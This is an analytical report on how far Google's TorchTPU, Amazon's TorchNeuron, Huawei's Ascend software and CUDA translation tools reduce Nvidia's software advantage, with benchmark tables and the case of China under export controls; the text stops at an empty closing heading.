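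How much this weakens Nvidia depends on whether the model runs after that change, whether it runs fast, and whether its developers can debug it and keep it working for years. Google has good evidence that popular models run on its chips, and Amazon has some. There is less evidence on speed, and hardly any from outside users on maintenance.

### How a TPU differs from a GPU

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in large matrix units, each a grid of multipliers that measures 256 by 256 in recent generations. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip can load each number once and use it many times. This is very efficient when the matrices fill the grid, but smaller matrices waste part of it. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), an account by Google's engineers, reports that many models have attention heads with 64 numbers per query, while current TPUs work best with 128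 or 256. A 64-number query covers only a quarter of one side of a 256-wide grid.

A GPU deals with slow memory by keeping thousands of threads ready and switching to another group whenever one group has to wait for data. A TPU's main core runs a single thread, so XLA, Google's compiler, has to schedule each data transfer in advance to have the data in place when the matrix unit needs it.

XLA needs the shape of every matrix to make this plan. When a shape changes, it normally has to compile the program again, which can take minutes for a large model. This is awkward for language models because people send them texts of many different lengths. The usual remedy is to pad each text with meaningless tokens up to one of a few fixed lengths. If each length is double the last, from 512 to 131,072 tokens, nine compiled programs are enough for every text up to the longest length. But a 700-token text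 is then padded to 1,024 tokens, so most layers do 46% more work than necessary. Attention, which compares every token with every other, does more than twice the necessary work.

Padding doesn't help with operators whose output size depends on the data. For example, `torch.nonzero` lists the positions of all non-zero entries in a tensor, so the length of its output isn't known until it runs. Mixture-of-experts models often use such operators to collect the tokens meant for each expert. *TorchTPU*, a conference slide deck by van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), lists these operators and 64-number heads as signs that researchers designed their models for GPUs.

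The dimensions of existing models give Nvidia some protection that is separate from CUDA. A team can replace an operator without changing what the model computes, but the size of an attention head is fixed once the model is trained. A company serving someone else's trained model has to accept the dimensions its designers chose, probably while using Nvidia's GPUs.

### Why PyTorch/XLA disappointed

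Google's first official way to run PyTorch on TPUs was PyTorch/XLA, from 2020. It recorded operators in a graph instead of running them immediately, and passed the graph to XLA only when the program needed a result or reached a marker the developer had added.

*Introducing TorchTPU* (2026), by the team that built its replacement, gives a frank list of faults:

- Developers had to change their source code to mark the parts that XLA should compile.
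- Compiling took far too long.
- There was no eager mode.
- Support for PyTorch's newer ways of splitting a model across chips arrived late.

The lack of an eager mode made debugging especially hard. Developers usually track down errors by printing values as a program runs. In PyTorch/XLA, printing a value changed how the program ran, because it forced the system to compile and run everything it had recorded so far.

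Basile and colleagues add that PyTorch/XLA needed every chip to run exactly the same program. Real PyTorch code often breaks this rule in small ways, such as having only one process write a log, and developers had to find and remove these differences.

In a Hacker News discussion of *TorchTPU*, a commenter called in-silico described training research models through PyTorch/XLA as "a mess of undocumented behavior and bugs", including runs that silently hung after eight hours. That is one anonymous comment, but The Stack quotes Google's engineering lead, Lee Howes, as saying that access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

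Some developers avoided the problem by rewriting their models in JAX. In *Porting nanochat to a TPU*, the developer tucan9389 describes moving nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model project, from PyTorch on eight H100s to JAX, and notes that several other JAX ports already existed. Such a rewrite is practical for a small project, but it would be a large part of the switching cost for a company with years of PyTorch code.

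### How TorchTPU runs a model

Google began TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and published the code on 20 October 2026. To run a model on a TPU instead of an Nvidia GPU, a developer replaces `model.to("cuda")` with `model.to("tpu")`. TorchTPU uses PrivateUse1, the slot that PyTorch's dispatcher reserves for new chips, so PyTorch sends it each operator as it would for any other device. TorchTPU translates the operator into StableHLO, and XLA turns that into machine code. A cache stores the machine code for reuse when the same operator appears with the same input shapes.

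There are three eager modes. Debug runs one operator at a time, waits for it to finish and checks that the program hasn't read beyond the edge of a tensor. Strict, the default, also sends operators one at a time, but Python keeps running while the TPU works, as it does with a GPU. DeferAndFuse briefly holds operators back and merges them into larger programs, which reduces traffic to main memory.

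In compiled mode, TorchDynamo captures a graph of the model, as it does on a GPU. TorchTPU then translates the whole graph into StableHLO, and XLA compiles it.

Van Greunen and colleagues published times for all four modes in spring 2026. The table gives seconds per step, and only times in the same row are comparable.

| Model and task | Debug | Strict | DeferAndFuse | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
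| Gemma 3 270M, training, one TPU | 2.9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward pass, one TPU | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, one TPU | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, eight TPUs | 48 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

A developer who changes only the device name gets Strict mode. In these tests, compiled mode was 1.6 to 14 times as fast as Strict mode. DeferAndFuse made up part of the difference, and all of it on eight TPUs, without compiling the whole model. The tested models are very small by current standards, and the software has had months of work since the tests.

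This route to the chip bypasses TorchInductor and Triton, the two parts of PyTorch that Dylan Patel expected to free developers from CUDA. Google's engineers chose XLA because it already worked well on TPUs, they could reuse what they had built for eager mode, and XLA can schedule calculations to overlap with data exchange between chips. But Triton kernels written for GPUs can't be used on this route, so somebody has to write equivalents for the TPU.

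Developers can write those kernels in Pallas, the JAX extension, and call them like ordinary PyTorch functions. They can also use Helion, the PyTorch team's kernel language, which lets them write one kernel for both GPUs and TPUs. Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* also mentions Tokamax, a library of ready-made kernels.

TorchTPU also allows the small differences between processes that PyTorch/XLA couldn't handle. If XLA compiled a different program for each chip, two chips could wait for each other forever. TorchTPU avoids this by putting every exchange of data into a separate small program, but this interrupts the merging of operators. For large training runs, Google therefore recommends TorchTitan, a PyTorch training system that can capture an entire training step as one XLA program.

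### How many models run on a TPU?

In spring 2026, van Greunen and colleagues reported an automatic test of 4,315 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Of these, 2,968 (69%) ran on both a CPU and a TPU. TorchTPU didn't yet have the operators that 289 models needed, and 19 models ran into bugs. The remaining 1,039 failed because of problems with the test scripts, the system or the models. Excluding those, about 91% of the models worked.

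Only 14 missing operators stopped the 289 models. A chip maker can therefore support nearly all of PyTorch and still be unable to run one model in fifteen. The same figures show that missing operators take little work to add once somebody has found them.

By October, TorchTPU supported about 450 ATen operators, not counting those that PyTorch builds from other operators. These included all the core operators that the major deep learning architectures need for both the forward and backward passes. The team also reported that it had validated the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face without modifying them. These range from language models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama to older image and speech models such as ResNet and Whisper.

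This is strong evidence that a popular model will run, but weaker evidence that a company's own code will. The most downloaded models are public and are variations on a few dozen designs, so Google's engineers can retest them after every change. They can't do that for a bank's private model that uses an operator one of its employees wrote in CUDA.

### How fast do they run?

The TorchTPU team says it wants developers to be able to run a model on a TPU by changing only the device name. But in *Introducing TorchTPU*, Basile and colleagues say this isn't enough for peak speed, because the model's tensor shapes, its operators and the way it is split across chips may all favour GPUs. They advise developers to get correct results first, then find the parts that are poorly suited to the TPU and redesign them or write custom kernels.

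Google's main evidence on training speed is model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed used for the calculations the model requires. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If a chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens a second, it does 480 trillion useful operations a second, a utilisation of 48%.

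Google reached up to 52% on Qwen3-8B with TorchTPU and TorchTitan, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 57.4% on a model of similar size with MaxText, Google's JAX-based training system. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that PyTorch users give up perhaps a tenth of the speed that JAX users get, which is a small loss if it saves them from rewriting a model.

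Both numbers are best results from Google's own engineers, who had tuned the settings for the model. They don't measure what a newcomer would get in the first week. Google (2026) also announced ten results on its TPUs and on Nvidia's GPUs in the November round of MLPerf Training, but entries to that benchmark don't measure this either.

Google has tested TorchTPU on as many as 8,192 Ironwood chips, its seventh-generation TPU, and reports that speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips. That many chips is enough for nearly any customer, but the few laboratories that train the largest models may want more, and JAX is still ahead for them. Google Cloud says that JAX and Pathways, its system for coordinating many machines, can use over a million TPUs in one training cluster.

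Inference, at least, has been tested outside Google. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, using 8-bit numbers and a version of vLLM built on TorchTPU. The TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar, an impressive result for software that was still in private beta. The result also contradicts the argument that rivals' software always uses their hardware poorly.

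However, the test used single requests, not the long agent sessions that had exposed weaknesses in AMD's software. The 50% figure also applies to Nvidia's ordinary servers, not its faster 72-GPU racks. SemiAnalysis credits the speed to kernels that engineers had written in Pallas and tuned for the TPU's matrix units, so achieving it took more than changing a device name. It also thanks teams at Google and Inferact for their work. Its *AI inference glossary* explains more generally that TorchTPU lets vLLM and SGLang reuse their ordinary PyTorch code for models and scheduling, but the kernels remain specific to the TPU.

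vLLM users get those kernels without writing any themselves, but the kernels help less with models that Google's engineers haven't tuned.

Zenteiq, an Indian AI company, increased its output on 1,000 older TPUs from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens a day, according to 智东西. Its founder credits a system based on llm-d, which routes requests to the servers best placed to answer them. The comparison is between two ways of running TPUs, so it doesn't show how TPUs compare with Nvidia's chips or how much TorchTPU contributed.

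### Why Amazon's customers avoided Trainium

Amazon had more reason than Google to fear CUDA, because its cloud business, AWS, rents out both Nvidia's GPUs and its own chips. Internal documents reported by Business Insider in 2024 showed that AWS's largest customers had used Amazon's Trainium chips 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in the previous year. They had used Inferentia, Amazon's chip for running finished models, 2.7% as much. Amazon employees blamed this partly on the strong appeal of CUDA, and wrote that customers' early attempts to use Amazon's chips had "exposed friction points and stifled adoption".

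These figures are some of the best evidence that CUDA is a barrier. Customers could rent either chip from Amazon, under the same kind of contract and often in the same data centres. Amazon's executives also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in private, and they were more upbeat in public. But the figures don't isolate the effect of CUDA. Trainium was then a first-generation chip, much slower than Nvidia's best, so many customers would have chosen Nvidia even if the software had been equally good.

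Customers had another reason to hesitate about Amazon's chips, because AWS has offered three different ways to run PyTorch on them. The 2019 version only ran trained models on the first Inferentia. The 2022 version added training and relied on PyTorch/XLA, which had the faults already described. The latest, TorchNeuron, works only on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Nvidia has also stopped supporting old chips, but a developer who wrote PyTorch code for its GPUs in 2019 hasn't had to learn two new systems since.

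### How TorchNeuron works

Amazon announced TorchNeuron on 19 October 2026 and released it as an open-source public beta the next day. Like TorchTPU, it uses PrivateUse1. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (2026) presents `.to('neuron')` as the only change needed to run a simple training loop. Code that uses PyTorch's newer device-neutral commands doesn't need that change. To use compiled mode, developers also have to select the Neuron backend.

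In eager mode, TorchNeuron translates each operator into StableHLO, which Amazon's compiler turns into a program for the chip. A setting that is off by default merges queued operators, much as DeferAndFuse does on a TPU, but AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* warns that merging can slightly change the results. In compiled mode, TorchDynamo captures the graph and Amazon's compiler processes it, so Amazon, like Google, bypasses TorchInductor and Triton.

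If TorchNeuron lacks an operator in eager mode, the operator runs on the CPU and the developer sees a warning. The model still works, but its data may have to move to the CPU and back at every step. In compiled mode, an operator that the compiler can't translate stops the whole compilation by default. A model can therefore run in eager mode and then fail when its developers compile it to make it faster.

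Changing input shapes cause more trouble on Amazon's Trainium chips than on Google's TPUs. Google has added a way to compile one program for a range of sizes, although the TorchTPU team was still working on recompilation in 2026. The compiled mode of Amazon's TorchNeuron doesn't support varying shapes yet. According to a PyTorch Korea post, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), developers have to turn off dynamic shapes explicitly, and the software recompiles for each new input shape. Hugging Face and AWS strongly recommend padding the inputs and giving the KV cache a fixed size.

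Amazon has its own language for custom kernels, the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI). A developer who uses an NKI kernel in training also has to write its backward version, which calculates how the model's numbers should change. So to use a custom CUDA kernel in training on Amazon's chips, a team would have to write two kernels in a language that is useful only on those chips.

Number formats can also cause problems. TorchNeuron runs 64-bit floating-point arithmetic in 32 bits, which hardly matters for language models but could make a scientific calculation too imprecise. The 8-bit formats that many AI companies now use require a Trainium3 chip.

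Amazon has published less evidence of success than Google. AWS runs PyTorch's own operator tests and publishes the results with every release. It also says Hugging Face's main libraries work on Trainium without special code. But it doesn't give figures comparable to Google's 5,000 models, 8,192 chips or 52% utilisation.

Some outside users have given encouraging reports. Deepgram, a speech AI company, reported gains on Trainium2, though they came after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026). Daniel Svonava, who runs the software company Superlinked, told Parameter that the lack of software had kept his company away from Trainium and that this barrier "has been removed". The same article attributes the new interest in Trainium mostly to the shortage of Nvidia's chips. If so, some customers may have switched because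 they couldn't get Nvidia's chips, and better software only made the switch tolerable.

### Who can find and fix the faults?

Debugging on Google's and Amazon's chips is now much more like debugging on a GPU. A developer can stop the program at any line, print a tensor and continue. PyTorch's standard profiler, which measures how long each part of a program takes, works with both backends. On Amazon's Trainium, Neuron Explorer links each event on the chip to the line of Python that caused it. Google's Debug mode catches errors that would otherwise appear much later as a crash or a wrong answer.

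Fixing some problems takes knowledge that few PyTorch users have. On a TPU, a program may be slow because a tensor's shape leaves the matrix unit half empty, or because a small change in the input keeps triggering the compiler. Neither looks like a mistake in the Python code. Google has an add-on for AI coding assistants, still in preview, that reads crash logs, finds bottlenecks and writes Pallas kernels. It could make switching considerably easier, because knowledge of the chip is the scarce skill. Amazon has used AI agents in its own testing of TorchNeuron, according to *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Hundt, 2026).

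The specialists who build these systems are scarce too. Google's April account of TorchTPU and Amazon's October announcement of TorchNeuron both list Robert Hundt as an author.

Maintenance also depends on what each chipmaker chooses to support. TorchNeuron's first release required PyTorch 2.14, and its installable package works only on Ubuntu 26.04, so a company with older systems would have to upgrade them before trying the software. According to a SemiAnalysis article on Trainium3, Amazon planned to support at launch only the ways of grouping the chip's cores that expert kernel writers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted. Most researchers would prefer to treat eight cores as one, but Amazon didn't plan to offer that until mid-2026.

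The same article argues that millions of outside developers gave CUDA its competitive advantage by contributing to the software around it, and that Amazon is opening its code in the hope of attracting similar help. Google is doing the same. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici write in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026) that Google now works directly with the maintainers of PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and Ray, a system for running jobs across many machines. That should prevent some of the problems of PyTorch/XLA, which fell behind as PyTorch changed.

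But outsiders have had the code for less than seven weeks, which is too short to test it on long training runs, through upgrades to new versions of PyTorch, or for rare faults such as in-silico's eight-hour hang. Developers who hit an obscure error on an Nvidia GPU can often find a solution online, but on Trainium they will, for now, more often have to ask Amazon.

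## What happened in China, where Nvidia's chips became hard to buy?

Customers of AMD, Google and Amazon can go back to Nvidia if the software disappoints them, but many Chinese companies can't, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted sales of Nvidia's chips. China is therefore the closest thing to a test of what happens when companies are forced to leave CUDA. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main replacement. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies lost good hardware along with the software, and lost both gradually.

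### Restrictions from both sides

The US introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for China, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In January 2026, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the US began case-by-case reviews of applications to export the H200, a stronger Hopper chip. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing then restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

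Chinese companies could also use CUDA by renting time abroad on Nvidia's best chips, which they couldn't legally buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). In November, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released a rule to stop this, and it took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

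Huang resigned that month and returned as chief executive 11 days later, but his return hasn't made things easier. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that Washington blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba the same day.

### Ascend and CANN

Each core of an Ascend chip combines a "cube" unit for matrix multiplication with a vector unit for other arithmetic, such as additions and exponentials. A separate engine moves data between the chip's memories. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from China Telecom's AI laboratory, describes the Ascend 910C as having a strong cube unit but a relatively weak vector unit and relatively slow memory.

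CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It includes a library of operators, a graph compiler, and HCCL, which exchanges data between chips as NCCL does on Nvidia's. Programmers write kernels in AscendC. A complete AscendC operator has one part that runs on the chip and another that runs on the CPU. The CPU part determines how to divide the data and launches the kernel.

PyTorch reaches Ascend through a plug-in called torch_npu, which matches ATen operators to CANN kernels. vLLM also has a plug-in, vLLM-Ascend, which replaces large parts of the engine's code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that this route has no equivalent of TorchInductor, so operations that Huawei's library doesn't cover well run one at a time in eager mode. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, which developers can use instead of PyTorch.

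### Two models on sixteen chips

Zheng Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set out to run two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version used 8-bit numbers and took up about 300 gigabytes. It graded answers from 20 other language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. The other used 16-bit numbers, took up about 540 gigabytes, and included part of the Qwen3.5 model to answer questions about pictures.

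Both versions eventually worked. The version that handles images scored 57.8% on the MMMU benchmark and 48.0% on its harder variant, MMMU-Pro, which matched or beat the same model in its original framework. But Yu first had to write 12 patches for Huawei's vLLM plug-in, and sorted the problems into eight classes.

| Class of fault | What happened | What Yu did |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operators and features | The engine crashed at start-up or on the first real request | Applied the 12 patches at every start |
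| Splitting a model across chips | Two features meant to increase speed failed with pictures, and another error corrupted the output | Turned off the features and patched the error |
| Kernel faults | Under sustained load, kernels used invalid memory addresses and the process died | Restarted it automatically |
| Graph compilation | Capturing graphs was experimental and could cause hangs | Used eager mode for the picture model |
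| Advanced features | Speculative decoding was unstable, and its settings changed between versions | Turned it off in the safest set-up |
| Speed | Throughput fell when more than about four streams of requests ran at once | Limited the number of streams |
| Reliability and diagnosis | Error messages were mostly codes that didn't identify the cause | Checked the service every 30 seconds |
| Fragmentation | Correct results depended on one combination of versions, settings and patches | Fixed all the versions |

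Some of the worst faults stayed hidden at first. The plug-in set aside memory for V4's sparse attention only if the model was labelled as text-only, so the picture model started normally and crashed on its first real prompt. Another fault corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. V4 passes several parallel streams of intermediate results from layer to layer. When Yu divided the layers between two groups of chips, the plug-in merged these streams at the boundary and then made identical copies of the result. Yu's paper gets the name of this part of V4 wrong, but its description of the bug is specific enough to be credible.

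Hardly any requests had to wait with four streams, but with six, dozens were waiting, more failed, and each stream's throughput fell to roughly a fifth. Starting the service took several minutes. Yu presents these as rough observations and didn't run the same work on Nvidia's chips, so they don't show how much slower Ascend was.

### Paying again with every version

Yu's patches fit one version of the vLLM-Ascend plug-in. The plug-in lags behind the main vLLM project, so every upgrade means patching, tuning and testing again. Yu calls this a recurring "tax" and says engineering, more than hardware, dominates the total cost of using the chips. The paper doesn't estimate this work in hours or money.

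The switching cost *S* in the earlier sums was a single payment. With *u* upgrades a year at a cost of *m* each, the cost over *t* years becomes

*S* + *u* × *t* × *m*

If each upgrade takes two engineers two weeks and the company upgrades every quarter, the work adds up to 16 engineer-weeks a year, or about $154,000 at the $500,000 per person-year assumed earlier. That is nearly $10,000 per chip each year for a company with one 16-chip server, but about $1.50 per chip for a company with 100,000 chips. A recurring cost therefore discourages small customers even more than a one-time cost does, and it will continue until the software stabilizes.

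### Young software or weak chips?

Most of the faults Yu describes came from new software. All 12 patches changed the plug-in's code. The kernel faults look like hardware failures because the chip itself reported them, but Yu suspects they came from rare errors in Huawei's operator library.

The Ascend chip's limited memory made one of these problems harder to avoid. The software could split each layer across at most eight chips, which would have put 67.5 of the 540 gigabytes of weights on each chip, but an Ascend chip holds only 64. Yu therefore also had to divide the layers into two groups, which meant running code that the reference set-up had never used. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, would have held the weights, though with little room to spare.

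V4's novelty also caused trouble on other chips, including AMD's. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM didn't work well with V4, and had to repair the code that launched one of its kernels. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that Huawei's whole Ascend range supported V4 on the day of its release in April 2026, but Yu's experience in July suggests that this support was narrow. It may have covered the ordinary text model in a set-up Huawei had tested, but it didn't extend to a version that handled pictures and ran on two groups of chips.

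The best evidence on the effect of software alone comes from a training project that changed the code but kept the same chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes adapting DeepSeek-V4-Pro to problems such as scheduling and transport planning on Ascend 910Cs. With the public, open-source recipe, the chips did useful work at 11.67% of their peak arithmetic speed. Tuning the software raised that to 34.22%. A customer using the public recipe would have needed almost three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

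Before tuning, communication between chips took up 52% of the measured time on the chips. The backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 17% of the computing time, more than any other operation, but the vector units were doing arithmetic for less than a tenth of that pass. During ordinary matrix multiplications, the cube units were busy 85–95% of the time. PyTorch's eager mode also broke other calculations into tiny pieces. The team counted 206,503 kernel launches in one training step, and 58% of those kernels finished in under 20 microseconds.

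Huawei's library was therefore good at the operations every model uses but poor at the ones DeepSeek had recently invented. Nvidia's customers can often wait for someone else to fill such gaps, but the Shenzhen team had to rewrite kernels itself, with help from an AI agent it built. The team found such agents harder to use for Ascend than for Nvidia's chips, partly because language models are trained on so much public CUDA code.

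The threefold gain probably exaggerates Nvidia's software advantage, since an untuned recipe for a new model would run slowly on Nvidia's chips too. It also doesn't measure the limits of Ascend's hardware. China Telecom's engineers worked around one of these, Ascend's weak vector units, by giving their largest Xing 4 model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. If Chinese labs keep designing open models around Ascend, Nvidia may lose some of the advantage it gets from models designed for GPUs.

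### Which models did Chinese chips train?

News reports often say that a model "runs on" Chinese chips, which can refer to very different achievements. Pre-training, the long first stage, builds a model from scratch on trillions of tokens. Post-training adapts an already pre-trained model, usually with far less computing, and serving only runs the model.

Huawei was among the first to pre-train a very large model on its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 chips at 30% of their peak speed, and reports performance on par with DeepSeek-R1's. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes another Huawei model. Because Huawei makes the chips, these models are weaker evidence of what outside customers could do with them.

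Other developers have since published similar accounts. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that China Telecom trained a 29-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend and used 8,192 chips to pre-train one with 285 billion. Smaller projects include the language model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and the image generator in the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). The image generator used chips from Hygon, another Chinese maker, whose software is compatible with AMD's ROCm. The report says that adapting the training code still took "substantial software engineering", with help from the hardware supplier.

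| Model | Chinese chips used | Stage done on them |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | About 6,000 Ascend | All training |
| Xing 4, 29 billion parameters | Ascend | All training |
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training |
| Index SLM | 128 Ascend 910B | Pre-training on 2.8 trillion tokens, in about 28 days |
| JuZhou 1.0 | 224 Hygon K100 AI | Training, and compression into a faster model |
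| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | Ascend 910C | Post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ascend 950 | Serving |

In June, the Shenzhen government announced what was probably the same V4-Pro project and put its size at 1,000 chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek had already built the model, so the project doesn't show that Ascend chips could have trained it from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

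Some problems are also easy to miss in small training runs but matter more in large ones. When China Telecom's engineers stopped background programs from competing with training for CPU time, throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

Technical reports overstate how well training goes, because developers seldom publish one about a failed run. The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

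The evidence for calling DeepSeek's V4 a break from Nvidia, as people often do, concerns how the model runs and doesn't establish which chips trained it. According to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report says the company checked its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the next model as a possible step from inference to full training on Ascend, which implies that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on other chips, most likely Nvidia's. The plan for V5 is itself uncertain, since TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces it to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper.

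### DeepSeek's service on Ascend

DeepSeek has gone much further with serving models. On 30 September 2026, it released versions of its main kernel libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, along with Ascend support for TileLang, the kernel language it also uses on Nvidia's chips. On 1 December, it published DeepInfer, the software behind its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek uses DeepInfer to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell.

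According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), DeepSeek says the Ascend 950 machines handle prompts averaging 98,000 tokens and that each card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Vultr charged $3.50 an hour to rent a B200, so a card that earns $17.60 an hour probably pays for itself. But that figure depends on DeepSeek's prices as well as the chip's speed, and DeepSeek gives no equivalent for Nvidia's chips. The article also appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has its own reasons to present the news favorably.

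In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", which seems to contradict Yu's study. But they looked at a newer chip three months after Yu, and at kernels written by DeepSeek's own engineers, whereas Yu relied on a public plug-in and had to repair it alone. The software could well be mature enough for a laboratory that writes its own kernels and still be hard for everyone else to use.

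Shan and Patel also describe a problem that better software can't solve. Only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so the company sells the Ascend 950 in many weaker variants. DeepSeek works with Huawei partly because it can't buy all the computing it needs elsewhere.

### What did leaving cost?

Huawei published its report on Pangu Ultra MoE less than three years after the first export controls. DeepSeek took about four years to serve a current model to the public on Ascend, and if its reported plan holds, it will take about five to train one. These delays are a poor measure of how long it takes to replace CUDA, because for most of that time Chinese companies could buy weaker Nvidia chips or rent better ones abroad, so they had less reason to hurry. A complete and sudden ban might have made them switch faster, or it might only have made their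 models worse.

We also can't tell from the delays how much CUDA mattered apart from the chips, because a company that struggled on Ascend had less memory per chip, too few chips and unfamiliar software all at once. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's products in 2026, but they could have wanted them for the hardware alone. Companies that adopted Ascend often did so under pressure from Beijing, so their choice doesn't prove that it was the better buy.

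China's experience counts against the strongest claim for CUDA, that nobody can build frontier AI services without it. But the companies that managed without it were Huawei, which makes the chips; China Telecom, a state-owned giant; and DeepSeek, which already had some of the best kernel writers in the world. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted by Chu, expects DeepInfer to spare small teams most of this work. For now, it can help only teams that want the same model, because the public version supports only V4.1-Flash. That version also handles only offline batches of requests, not a live service like DeepSeek's.

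## Can existing CUDA code be translated or rewritten automatically?

A company that leaves Nvidia has to move the CUDA code its own programmers wrote, such as a bank's risk model or a laboratory's custom operator, even if the new chip supports PyTorch well. It can use software that translates CUDA for other chips, or ask an AI model to rewrite the kernels.

### Where translation starts

HIPIFY, the AMD tool that turns CUDA source code into HIP, comes in two versions. One searches for CUDA names and replaces them. The other first analyses the program as a compiler would, so it handles complicated code better. Neither can do much with PTX instructions embedded in the source, or with Nvidia functions that have no AMD counterpart, so programmers have to fix those by hand. HIP code also compiles for Nvidia's chips, so a team can keep one version of its program.

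SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, leaves the source code as it is. It replaces Nvidia's compiler with one that compiles CUDA, including much embedded PTX, into machine code for AMD's GPUs. When the program calls one of Nvidia's closed libraries, SCALE passes the call to AMD's equivalent, if there is one.

ZLUDA works on compiled programs, so its users don't need the source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver, takes the PTX that the program tries to load and translates it for another maker's GPU. This method is the most convenient but the hardest to make reliable. *HETGPU* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ZLUDA correctly translated only about 2.5% of the low-level code patterns in a benchmark. ZLUDA's developers have improved it since, and an application may need only a small part of what a benchmark covers.

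hetGPU, the research system that Yang and colleagues built, aims to let one compiled program run on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Tenstorrent. Its compiler turns the program into a neutral instruction language with no fixed number of threads per group. When the program starts, hetGPU translates these instructions for whichever chip it finds. It can even pause a kernel at a point where all the threads wait for each other, save their data and continue on another maker's chip. But the prototype's compiler starts from CUDA C++ source. The "unmodified GPU binaries" in the paper's abstract are programs compiled with hetGPU, so the system doesn't rescue an old CUDA program whose source is lost.

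| Tool | What it needs | What it produces | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPIFY | CUDA source | HIP source | Embedded PTX, functions missing from HIP |
| SCALE | CUDA source | A program for AMD's GPUs | Library calls without an AMD equivalent |
| ZLUDA | A compiled CUDA program | Translated kernels, made as the program runs | Instructions and functions it doesn't yet cover |
| hetGPU | CUDA source, in the prototype | One program for four makers' chips | Existing compiled programs, features specific to one chip |

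Developers can keep writing CUDA with SCALE and ZLUDA, so switching away from Nvidia's chips takes little work. But Nvidia still controls the language, and both tools need updating whenever Nvidia adds to it.

### A sum that comes out wrong

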